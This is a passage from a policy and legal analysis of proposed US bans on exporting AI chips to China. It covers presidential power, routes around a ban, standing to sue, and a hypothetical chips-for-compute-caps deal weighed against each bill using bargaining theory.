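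The lack of a waiver would matter less under the 18-month ban reported in the fiscal 2027 defense agreement. If the ban expires on schedule, negotiators could promise chips for a later date and set up inspections in the meantime. Under the standalone bills, they would have to wait longer and then justify changing the limits for all buyers, not just those covered by the deal.

Congress could also combine parts of the earlier laws into a narrower waiver. The waiver could require a signed agreement limiting China's computing power and an assessment of whether inspectors could verify it, as in the Iran review act, and could expire after 90 days unless Congress extended it, as in the old arms export law. None of the published chip bans has such a clause. The expiry date would be the hardest part to set. It would stop a president from relying on a weak agreement for long, but 90 days is too short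 for China to plan a data center around, and a longer period would give the president more time to ship chips that nobody could get back.

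## What a president could still do under these statutes

If a ban had no waiver, a president's boldest way to get chips to China would be to claim that Congress had no power to impose the ban. A post that David Sacks endorsed in January 2026 came close to this claim. As Rude Vulture quotes it, the post said the AI OVERWATCH Act would "take away President Trump's authority as Commander in Chief."

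### Does a ban invade presidential power?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. The president commands the armed forces, receives ambassadors and makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and courts have read these powers as putting the president in charge of diplomacy. None of these presidential powers explicitly covers exports. As Khawam points out, the president controls exports through powers that Congress delegated in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and other statutes.

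Courts judge such conflicts by a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Truman relied partly on the commander-in-chief power, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. In a concurring opinion that later courts adopted, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. If Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. If the president defies a statute, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution grants a power that Congress cannot limit.

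ECRA leaves the decision to the executive, so a president who licenses a Blackwell chip for China today acts with Congress's authorization. If a statute banned the export, a president who issued the same license would be acting against the will of Congress.

Presidents seldom win from that position. The main exception is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports. The Court held that only the president may recognize foreign governments and their territory, but it rejected a broader claim of exclusive presidential power over foreign relations. Letting a private company sell chips to a Chinese cloud company looks much more like commerce than recognition. In February 2026 the Court also read presidential trade powers narrowly, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a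 1977 emergency law did not authorize tariffs.

An opinion piece on Townhall (2026) argues that export controls belong to foreign policy and national security, where the Constitution gives the executive broad authority. It accepts that Congress may oversee the president but objects to "rigid frameworks" that replace presidential judgment. The Constitution makes no such distinction, and Congress has banned exports before. The notice procedure has an even stronger legal basis. Khawam notes that no court has struck down the joint-resolution procedure for arms sales.

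The president can fire the official who would sign the certifications, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), who is a political appointee. That weakens the same piece's warning that the bill would shift power to permanent officials whom voters cannot remove. The warning still has some basis, because career staff do much of the work on interagency licensing committees.

The constitutional objection is much stronger against limits on negotiating. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The Justice Department concluded that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to diplomacy, and the office met Chinese officials despite the ban. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law. A president could probably rely on the Justice Department's reasoning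 to discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with China even if a chip statute prohibited it.

An executive agreement might not be enforceable if it conflicts with a statute. In *United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because it conflicted with a statute and because the power to regulate foreign commerce belonged to Congress. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds. A treaty can override an earlier statute if it takes effect without further legislation, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so an ordinary law would usually be easier to pass.

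### How BIS classifies a chip

Exporters normally classify their own products but can ask BIS for a formal ruling when they are unsure. These rulings give BIS some influence over which chips count as "substantially similar" to those on its control list and so fall under the bills' catch-all clauses. If a new chip fell just below every numerical limit in the SAFE Chips Act, BIS could rule that it was not substantially similar to anything on the list and license it in any quantity.

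A president would have much less discretion over the numerical limits. The SAFE Chips Act, as published by the U.S. Senate, and Representative Brian Mast's June text both freeze the formula for total processing performance (TPP), so BIS could not lower a chip's score by changing the formula. Anyone with the maker's data sheet could check the score.

Chips with some of their circuits turned off are harder to score. Chipmakers commonly sell such parts, and neither bill has a rule for scoring one whose limits a customer could remove. BIS might accept a B300 that software had slowed to the speed of an H20. If Chinese engineers undid the restriction, they would have a full Blackwell chip. The sale would depend on a very generous interpretation of "theoretical peak", the speed used in the TPP formula, but BIS would make that interpretation.

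If BIS ruled that a chip is not covered, the administration would also not have to notify Congress, and Mast's text does not require BIS to report the ruling itself to the committees. BIS could make this ruling for few data-center chips, because the text's low memory threshold covers nearly all of them.

### Chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers

A president could offer more under the exclusion for chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centers. BIS's current rules have a similar exclusion, but with a TPP ceiling of 4,800. The SAFE Chips Act and Mast's text have no such ceiling. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has a TPP of about 6,700, so it exceeds BIS's limit but would fall outside both bills. BIS could license it for China without violating the ban or notifying Congress.

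By TPP alone, 100,000 of these cards equal about 42,000 H200s. The cards are much less useful for training large models, because each has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for an H200, and no fast direct link to other cards. They can still run smaller models well. Nvidia's license terms forbid using its gaming software in data centers, but Chinese companies have put earlier gaming cards into servers.

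Nvidia could not escape the ban by selling the B300 as a gaming chip, because the exclusion covers only chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. It is less clear whether the ban covers finished computers such as Nvidia's DGX Station, a desk-side machine built around a processor from the B300's family. Mast's text, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes products as well as chips, so an official could argue that a desk-side computer falls outside the ban even though its processor does not. The better reading is that shipping the computer also means shipping the processor. Congress could settle the matter by applying the exclusion to a product only when the chip inside also qualifies.

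### Votes to raise the limits

Once the SAFE Chips Act's 30-month freeze ended, a president could allow the export of almost any chip through a vote of the End-User Review Committee. The bill would let a simple majority of the committee raise the limits for every company in China, while BIS's regulations require a unanimous vote to remove one company from the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist.

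The bill sets no maximum for the new limits, so the committee could raise them past the B300 in one step. The limits would also rise for Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS would have to rely on its own policy to keep refusing licenses for those countries. The required briefing to Congress might embarrass the administration over this but would not stop the change.

Mast's text requires a committee vote and a finding of "no adverse impact" on national security, which an official might have trouble making for Russia as well as China. If the ban in the fiscal 2027 defense bill expires after 18 months, the president would need neither.

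### Selling more chips below the line

The president could also sell weaker chips in much larger numbers. A million H20s have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion, the same as roughly 150,000 H200s, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of more than 830,000 H200s. Such a sale could be far more useful to China for running trained models than its TPP suggests.

The SAFE Chips Act would allow this sale without notice to Congress. The fiscal 2027 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act might make the sale difficult to approve. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, that version would require officials to sign a certification about American supply and factory capacity, and here they would have to sign it for a million chips that Nvidia had not yet made.

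### Relief outside the chip bills

A president could offer China many things other than AI chips. The table shows which ones the bills would affect.

| Relief | Who can grant it now | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs on Chinese goods | The president and the US Trade Representative | No clause in the chip bills |
| A smaller charge on H200 sales | The president | No clause in the chip bills |
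| Removal from the Entity List | The End-User Review Committee, unanimously | No clause in the chip bills |
| Chip-design software and aircraft engine parts | BIS | No clause in the chip bills |
| High-bandwidth memory sold separately | BIS | Denial under the SAFE Chips Act, notice under the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Chipmaking machines and servicing | BIS, with allied governments | The MATCH Act |
| Rented chips in other countries | BIS, in part | The remote-access language in the fiscal 2027 package |

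Read literally, the SAFE Chips Act would also ban sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in an H200 or a B300. The act covers any data-center product under the same control-list number as AI processors, and BIS put high-bandwidth memory under that number in December 2024. Huawei needs this memory for its own AI chips, and Chinese officials reportedly asked for relief on it during the 2025 trade talks. Under that reading, the president could no longer offer China that concession, whether or not the sponsors intended this.

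In 2025 the administration twice eased other export controls in return for Chinese concessions, and none of the chip bills would have prevented either deal. In May it restricted sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft engine parts and other goods. It lifted the restrictions in July, after China agreed to speed up exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In November, BIS suspended for a year a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This was part of a truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths.

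ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, got relief on the condition that it accept monitoring. In April 2018 BIS cut it off from American parts for violating an earlier settlement, and ZTE nearly had to close. After Xi Jinping raised the case with Trump, BIS lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine, new management and an outside compliance team. The Senate voted to restore the ban in its version of the fiscal 2019 defense bill, but negotiators removed that provision from the final act, which contains ECRA. The ZTE case shows that American monitors can work inside a large Chinese company, though checking one company's records is much easier than verifying a national limit on computing power.

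Removing a company from the Entity List would not entitle it to buy Blackwell chips. Huawei, for example, would stay under the ban because its headquarters are in China, but it could more easily buy less advanced chips, software and test equipment. That might still be valuable to China, because the restrictions on Huawei cover many ordinary goods.

*Learning Resources* invalidated the tariffs imposed under the emergency law, so the president has fewer tariffs to bargain with. But other trade statutes still support many tariffs on Chinese goods. The president could also cut the 25 percent charge on H200s. That charge would come to about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, if it applied to the full price. A cut would help Chinese buyers only if Nvidia passed on the savings and Beijing let the chips in.

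The fiscal 2027 package would take away more of these choices than any standalone chip bill because, by Faisal's account, it also covers chipmaking machines and remote access. It is hard to know whether China would accept lower tariffs or Entity List removals instead of computing power. Beijing bargained over both in 2025 and then held up the H200s it was offered, so it may value those concessions more than people in Washington's chip debate assume.

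### Could a president simply not enforce the ban?

Trump has already suspended one law aimed at a Chinese company. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app from January 19, 2025. App stores and hosting companies that served TikTok after the ban began risked penalties of up to $5,000 per American user, a theoretical maximum of around $850 billion for TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect.

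On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok divestiture law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place. Trump did not certify this. He issued four more orders that year, and the last extended the suspension into January 2026.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set out the legal basis in letters to Apple, Google and other companies. She wrote that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the companies had not violated the law. She also wrote that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period.

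That theory is weak. A president may choose which cases to pursue, and *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) makes such choices hard to challenge in court. Promising companies that they may break a law goes further. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the president's duty to execute the laws includes a power to forbid their execution. The TikTok law also did not interfere with any power that belongs only to the president. But no court ordered the administration to enforce it before the matter ended.

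The companies' behavior is a better guide to what might happen with chips. Oracle and Akamai, which helped deliver TikTok's service, relied on Trump's promise almost immediately. Apple and Google did not return the app to their stores until February 13, after they had received letters from Bondi. A later administration could still seek civil penalties from them, because the government generally has five years to do so and a court might not treat the letters as binding.

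In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent. Critics questioned whether the arrangement ended ByteDance's control over the recommendation algorithm, as the law required. Trump had made the sale part of wider trade talks with China, so he had used a statutory ban as a bargaining tool for a year, even though Congress had given him only one 90-day extension.

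A chip ban would be harder to suspend than the TikTok ban, which officials could suspend simply by not enforcing it. Nvidia would have to ship chips without a license, and its freight companies and banks would have to take part. Exporters also file shipment records that identify the license they are using, so customs officers would have to let through shipments whose own records showed they were illegal. It would be simpler for BIS to grant a license anyway, but an official would then have to sign a document that the statute prohibits.

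Nvidia would take a serious risk either way. ECRA allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations and civil penalties of up to twice a transaction's value, or $6 billion on a $3 billion shipment. BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all. A license would give Nvidia a good defense, since courts are reluctant to punish people for relying on official permission, but its lawyers would know that the statute forbade the license. A shipment in mid-2028 would remain open to penalties until mid-2033, well after the next president takes office. The president could pardon any crime after the shipment, though it is less clear that a pardon would cover the civil penalties.

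Non-enforcement would be good enough for China to secure a single large delivery, because a later president could punish Nvidia but could not get the chips back. Non-enforcement would be a poor basis for several years of deliveries, because Nvidia would have to risk punishment again with each shipment.

### Who could sue over a forbidden license

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Most people who object to a chip sale could not show such an injury, because a citizen or advocacy group that considers the sale dangerous has only a general grievance about the government breaking the law.

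A rival chipmaker would have the best case for standing to sue. Courts often accept that a company is injured when the government unlawfully lifts a restriction on its competitor. If BIS licensed Nvidia's B300 for China but refused AMD's equivalent, AMD could point to lost sales. But AMD might prefer to apply for its own license, since it depends on BIS for its other exports. An American AI developer would have to prove that the chips would help a Chinese company take its customers, which a court might find too speculative.

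Members of Congress would also struggle to bring a case. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members could not sue over a loss of Congress's power. A full chamber would have a better chance, especially if BIS withheld a notice that the AI OVERWATCH Act required it to send. But a majority of that chamber would have to authorize the suit, and the law on such cases is unsettled.

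A plaintiff with standing would face another obstacle, because ECRA exempts "functions exercised under this part" from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge agencies. The SAFE Chips Act and Mast's text would add their bans to that part, so the exemption would cover them too, and neither text includes a right to sue.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims and stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the Supreme Court let a union leader sue the National Labor Relations Board for doing what its statute expressly prohibited. The Court has since kept such claims very narrow, requiring the agency to have violated a specific prohibition, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) it called them "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In 2022 a federal appeals court considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a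 Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labor. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings on human rights grounds, but it failed to win a preliminary injunction because the statute did not clearly rule them out.

The SAFE Chips Act's order to "deny any application" is specific enough that, if BIS licensed a B300, a court could find a violation without reviewing anyone's judgment about China. The AI OVERWATCH Act's certifications would be much harder to challenge, because a plaintiff would have to show that an official's assessment of national security was wrong. A finding of "no adverse impact" or a ruling on what counts as a data-center product would be hard to challenge for the same reason. A president who wanted to loosen the limits would therefore face less legal risk from reinterpreting a definition than from ignoring the ban.

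Because of ECRA's confidentiality rules, AMD might not learn of the license until the first chips had left. If AMD then sued and won, a judge could stop later shipments but not recover the first. Congress could strengthen the bills by applying the ordinary judicial review law to the ban and requiring BIS to publish any license for a restricted chip before the first shipment.

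## A sample compute deal tested against each bill

A president who obeyed the chip statutes and wanted limits on China's computing power could offer in return only the relief those statutes still allowed. Testing a hypothetical deal against each bill shows how much relief each would leave available. No government has proposed this deal, but its parts come from published proposals.

### Proposals to trade chips for limits

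In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests an AI version in which member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep outsiders from undercutting them. The paper is mainly about the United States and its allies, so offering China a place would stretch the idea to include the country that American chip controls target.

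*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes an agreement centered on the United States and China. Countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities and ban the largest training runs. The plan relies on governments' fear of superintelligence to get them to join and does not offer them chips in return. A much looser cap would require China to give up less, so an offer of chips might be enough to get it to agree.

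Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking such limits by having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the training run. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent methods of verification, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, but found that many of the tools did not exist yet.

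The sample deal limits how much computing power China has in large data centers. It doesn't restrict what the chips are used for, because that is harder to check than the number of chips. For example, 100,000 H200s in standard eight-chip servers draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, so a site of that size is hard to hide.

### What officials said in 2026

When Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the public argument over chips was about whether Trump would give too much away. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". White House spokesman Kush Desai answered that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Neither discussed what China might offer in return for chips.

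After the visit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

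No official from either government appears to have publicly linked chip relief to limits on computing power. The two countries could raise the subject in the dialogue, but Washington has so far used export controls to bargain over trade and rare earths.

### The terms and the timetable

Under the sample deal, China declares every data center with a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, the threshold in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule on remote access. No site may exceed 1.6 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H200s. A second ceiling covers all declared sites together, because a company could otherwise build many sites and link them. Chinese and American chips both count. Inspectors visit each site, count the chips of each type and multiply each count by that type's TPP.

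The United States pays in three stages:

1. On March 1, 2027, when the presidents sign and China declares its sites, BIS licenses 200,000 H200s.
2. On March 1, 2028, after a year of satisfactory inspections, it licenses 50,000 B30As, Nvidia's proposed half-size Blackwell chip.
3. On September 1, 2028, Chinese companies may rent up to 1.6 billion TPP in data centers outside China that non-Chinese companies own.

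The H200s have a combined TPP of about 3.2 billion, equal to that of 263,000 Huawei 910C chips. The B30As would add 1.5 billion. None of the buyers is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, because the AI OVERWATCH Act's military certification would rule out any that were.

The table gives results for a new license as if each bill had become law on December 31, 2026. It assumes that the Commerce Department files the AI OVERWATCH Act's strategy report that day and that officials start each procedure when it is due. "GAIN" is the Senate bill, S. 3150, and "OVERWATCH" is the standalone Senate bill, S. 4456. The fiscal 2027 rows use the reported terms because negotiators had not released the text as of December 4.

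| Law or bill | Relief | Result | Deciding clause | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | H200s | Allowed | Case-by-case review | March 1, 2027 |
| Current law | B30As | Allowed | BIS can approve despite a presumption of denial | March 1, 2028 |
| Current law | Remote use | Allowed | BIS can license new chips for sites that serve Chinese companies | September 1, 2028 |
| GAIN | H200s | Dependent on supply | Certification that no American order is late | March 22, 2027 |
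| GAIN | B30As | Dependent on supply | The same certification | March 22, 2028 |
| GAIN | Remote use | Allowed | The bill covers shipments and transfers only | September 1, 2028 |
| SAFE Chips | H200s | Forbidden | Order to deny every application | June 30, 2029 |
| SAFE Chips | B30As | Forbidden | The same order | June 30, 2029 |
| SAFE Chips | Remote use | Allowed | The bill covers shipments and transfers only | September 1, 2028 |
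| OVERWATCH | H200s | Allowed after delay | Four certifications and 30 days' notice | March 31, 2027 |
| OVERWATCH | B30As | Forbidden | Ban on restricted chips | December 31, 2028 |
| OVERWATCH | Remote use | Allowed | The bill covers shipments and transfers only | September 1, 2028 |
| Fiscal 2027 package | H200s | Allowed after delay | 30-day review | March 31, 2027 |
| Fiscal 2027 package | B30As | Allowed after delay | 18-month ban | June 30, 2028 |
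| Fiscal 2027 package | Remote use | Allowed or forbidden, depending on the final wording | Limits on remote access | September 1, 2028, if BIS may grant licenses |

### The H200s

American law would be a small obstacle to the first stage under every regime except possibly the SAFE Chips Act. Neither that act nor the GAIN AI Act cancels licenses BIS has already granted. If the deal's buyers already held licenses, Nvidia could ship to them on March 1, 2027, without a new application.

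China may not value this stage much. The stock of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November was three times what the deal offers. Nvidia has said that the licenses granted in May attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China were less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. Sales rose in the next quarter, so there was some demand. Still, a Chinese negotiator could fairly say that Washington was asking for concessions in return for access it had already granted.

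The standalone AI OVERWATCH Act would change that, because the text published by the U.S. Senate cancels every existing license for these chips. A president could then grant H200 licenses again. The certification on installed computing power would become easier to sign once China reached the deal's ceiling, because H200s would then replace Chinese chips.

Under the GAIN AI Act, the date would depend on Nvidia's orders from American customers. If Nvidia published its notice on March 1 and no American buyer responded, it could apply on March 22. If an American company asked for some of the chips on the last day, that company would have until April 12 to take material steps toward buying them. A single late American order for a comparable chip could delay the whole stage.

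### The cut-down Blackwell

The B30A shows the differences between the bills most clearly. Both the SAFE Chips Act and the standalone OVERWATCH bill would forbid its sale, and OVERWATCH's stricter limits for newer chips would also block a version that Nvidia had reduced to just under 21,000 TPP.

Under the standalone OVERWATCH bill, Trump would probably leave office before BIS could license this sale. BIS could not raise the limits before December 31, 2028, and the sale would still need 30 days' notice to Congress. If BIS could send that notice while the ban was still in force, it could grant the license on December 31. If it had to wait for the new limits, the earliest date would be January 30, 2029, ten days after Trump leaves office.

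A negotiator could instead offer a new chip with the H20's computing power and much faster memory, which S. 4456 would still let BIS license. Such a chip would be better for running models than for training them. It might therefore suit the United States better than the B30A in a deal meant to limit training, but China would probably see it as a smaller concession.

The fiscal 2027 package would delay the B30As by four months if the ban began when Trump signed the bill. Negotiators could write June 30, 2028, into the deal and lose little. The date would be later if the 18 months started with the strategy report instead. Early notice would also matter here, because BIS would otherwise need another 30 days after the ban ended.

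Nvidia would also have to reserve factory space for the B30As many months before March 2028. It has little reason to do so for Chinese orders because it has told investors to expect no revenue from China, as Faisal reports. Under the GAIN AI Act, it would then have to certify that making the chips would not reduce critical capacity for American buyers.

### Remote use

Access to rented chips is the easiest relief to offer under the standalone bills because they cover only exports and transfers of chips. Representative Brian Mast's June amendment, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, mentions remote access only in the security standards for trusted American companies.

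Under the SAFE Chips Act, China would therefore get the third stage, the rentals, on time but wait until mid-2029 for new licenses under the other two. The fiscal 2027 package could instead allow both kinds of chips and forbid the rentals, if negotiators wrote the remote-access language as a ban.

The two governments would probably disagree about whether rentals or hardware should come first. An American negotiator would want to start with rentals and leave hardware for last, because a data center operator can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes, while nobody can recover an H200 after delivery. A Chinese negotiator would want the hardware first for the same reason.

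### Easier to tighten than to loosen

The published bills neither require BIS to approve a license nor stop it from revoking one. Under the standalone OVERWATCH bill, BIS would need four certifications and 30 days to license the H200s, but it could revoke the license the next day without notifying either committee.

The GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) would eventually let BIS add technical tests to the definition of an advanced chip, but not remove any.

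The SAFE Chips Act would let BIS broaden or narrow the definition after 30 months, but BIS could probably widen the ban sooner. The act covers anything classified under the control-list entry for AI chips and does not limit this to the list in force on a particular date. If BIS added the H20 to that entry, it would have to deny every new H20 license. A later president could lift that ban by taking the H20 off the list, because the chip meets none of the act's numerical tests. Taking the H200 off the list would not lift the ban on it, because it meets five of those tests.

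The 24-month wait in S. 4456 applies to stricter definitions as well as looser ones. It would hardly restrain a president who wanted fewer exports, because BIS could refuse every application for a covered chip during the wait.

The main exception concerns American cloud companies. S. 3150 and S. 4456 would both stop BIS from applying certain license requirements to trusted companies that ship chips to their own data centers abroad. This would limit a president who wants tighter rules, and it could make more chips available for the deal's third stage. But BIS would write the standards for trusted companies and could approve very few. The clause also protects the American owner of the chips and gives a Chinese customer no right to use them.

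The bills would reduce what a president could promise China without making the remaining promises any harder for a successor to withdraw. The SAFE Chips Act goes furthest because the relief it leaves for new licenses is remote use, which a successor could withdraw fastest. A Chinese company that trained its models on rented chips in Malaysia could lose access the day after an American inauguration, even if China had obeyed every cap.

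The threat of withdrawing relief would let Washington enforce the caps if China broke the deal, so supporters of the bills might argue that relief should be easy to withdraw. But a president could use the same power when China had complied. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described a corporation's "right" to be sued as the power to make a promise, since nobody would lend to a company that could ignore its contracts. A president who can cancel a license for any reason, with little review by the courts, has the same difficulty making a promise that others will rely on.

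### Do tied hands help?

Limits on negotiators can also help them. Schelling gave the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the seller would sell for as little as $16,000. If the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied this to governments in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator needs terms that the other government accepts and that enough people at home will approve. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win approval at home a "win-set". A negotiator with a small win-set can refuse demands by pointing to the legislature, but if the win-set is too small, it contains nothing the other side will accept and the talks fail.

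Both effects could apply to the sample deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China will accept the caps in return for relief worth at least 5 points, and that it values the H200s at 2 points, the B30As at 4 and remote use at 3.

| | Relief available by January 20, 2029 | Total value to China | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | H200s, B30As, remote use | 9 | Yes, with 4 points to spare |
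| Standalone OVERWATCH bill | H200s, remote use | 5 | Just |
| SAFE Chips Act, new licenses only | Remote use | 3 | No |

Under current law, China knows that the president can offer 9 points and will press for all of them. The standalone OVERWATCH bill would stop the president from offering B30As, so the president could get the same caps for 5 points. This is the advantage Schelling described, in which a negotiator gains by having fewer options. Under the SAFE Chips Act, the president would have only 3 points to offer, and China would reject the deal.

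If China thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the next president will end remote use immediately, the rentals are worth only 2 points. The total falls to 8 under current law, which is still enough for a deal, but to 4 under the standalone OVERWATCH bill, which is not. The risk of cancellation matters more when a president has less relief to offer. If Beijing's refusal to import H200s means that it puts no value on them, the deal fails under the OVERWATCH bill even without that risk.

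Schelling's house buyer also had a price at which the sale could go ahead, and the bills have no equivalent. The SAFE Chips Act forbids selling Blackwells to China whatever China offers, including strict inspections, so a president could not use it to demand better terms for a sale before mid-2029.

China would also have to believe that the ban binds the president. Chinese officials saw Trump suspend the TikTok law for a year, so if a president says Congress has left him no choice, they may suspect he could find a way around this ban too.

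There is little historical evidence that leaders bargain better abroad when their power to make concessions is limited at home. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993), a collection of case studies of international bargaining, found that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands this way and usually gained little when they did. Those findings apply only loosely to the chip bills, because Congress would be tying the president's hands against his wishes, which should make the constraint more believable.

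The GAIN AI Act has a different weakness as a bargaining tool. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government fails to deliver on an agreement because it lacks support at home, rather than breaking it on purpose. A chip shortage would similarly prevent a government from delivering, so a careful Chinese negotiator would ask to delay the caps until the chips arrived.

The best argument for the bans is that they can keep a president from making concessions before any deal. In December 2025 Trump approved the H200 in return for a share of the proceeds, and China accepted no limits. If the SAFE Chips Act had already been law, the United States would still have the H200 to offer, though it could not have delivered any before the middle of 2028. A ban can preserve a concession for a later president to trade for something important. How much the concession is still worth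 by then depends on how quickly the chip loses value, and an H200 will be worth much less to China in 2029 than in 2025.

On balance, the case against the SAFE Chips Act is stronger than the case for it, because the bill leaves too little to trade. The fiscal 2027 package is closer to the kind of limit Schelling had in mind. It would keep Blackwells out of China's reach for 18 months, so China could not demand early delivery, and then, if the reports are right, let a president offer them.

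### Asking Congress to approve the relief

A president could also ask Congress to pass a statute permitting the export relief in a finished deal. The statute could authorize 200,000 H200s and 50,000 B30As for the inspected sites despite the chip bans, and leave the bans in place for everyone else. Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving the legislature makes a country's international promises more credible, because the government learns before signing what the legislature will support.

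Congress did something similar for India. In 2005 India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear reactors from its weapons program and open them to international inspectors. It eventually put 14 of its 22 reactors on the civilian list. American law did not allow nuclear trade with a country in India's position, so in 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president grant an exemption once India had met stated conditions. Congress approved the final agreement in October 2008, with a Senate vote of 86 to 13.

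The India deal closely resembles the sample deal, since in both one side opens facilities to inspection and the other provides restricted technology. It took more than three years, even though most members of Congress wanted India as a partner. On that schedule, Congress would not approve a deal signed in March 2027 until mid-2030, when the chips in it would be several generations old.

Congress has also voted for relief for China. Before 2000, China's normal tariff rates depended on a yearly presidential waiver. Congress made those rates permanent in 2000 as part of China's entry into the World Trade Organization, by 237 votes to 197 in the House and 83 to 15 in the Senate. The law ended the yearly uncertainty, but in 2018 Trump imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods under a different trade law, without asking Congress to repeal anything.

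A statute for a compute deal would have to close that kind of gap. It could let BIS revoke the deal's licenses only after finding that China broke the caps. It would also need to limit the president's use of the 1977 emergency powers law. Presidents relied on that law to keep most export controls running between 2001 and 2018, after the previous export statute lapsed, so a future president could try to use it to block the deal's shipments. A later Congress could still repeal the arrangement, but only by passing a new law, while today BIS can end a license on its own.

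The current Congress would almost certainly refuse to approve a compute deal. Elizabeth Warren told reporters during Xi's visit that legislation should set AI export policy, according to Roll Call, and a vote on a deal would technically satisfy that demand. But in December, Faisal quotes her summing up the three bills in the defense package as "Don't send chips to China". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the chip-tracking bill 42 to 0 in March. A president would have to persuade many of these members that a verified cap protects the United States better than a ban.

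The tracking bill also shows how inspections could become a problem. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, urged congressional leaders to keep the bill out of the defense bill, warning that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would do harm. Beijing may also distrust tracked chips. The sample deal avoids some of these concerns by having inspectors count the chips by hand, but Beijing would have to let them in.

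Congress could make approval more practical by promising a vote in advance. For many trade agreements, it has agreed to vote by a deadline, with no amendments and no filibuster. The most recent of these laws stopped covering new agreements in 2021. A similar clause in a chip ban would let a simple majority of the Senate approve the relief in a compute deal. The president could then tell China that Blackwells were available on terms Congress would accept, and China would know when to expect an answer. None of the published chip bills contains such a clause.
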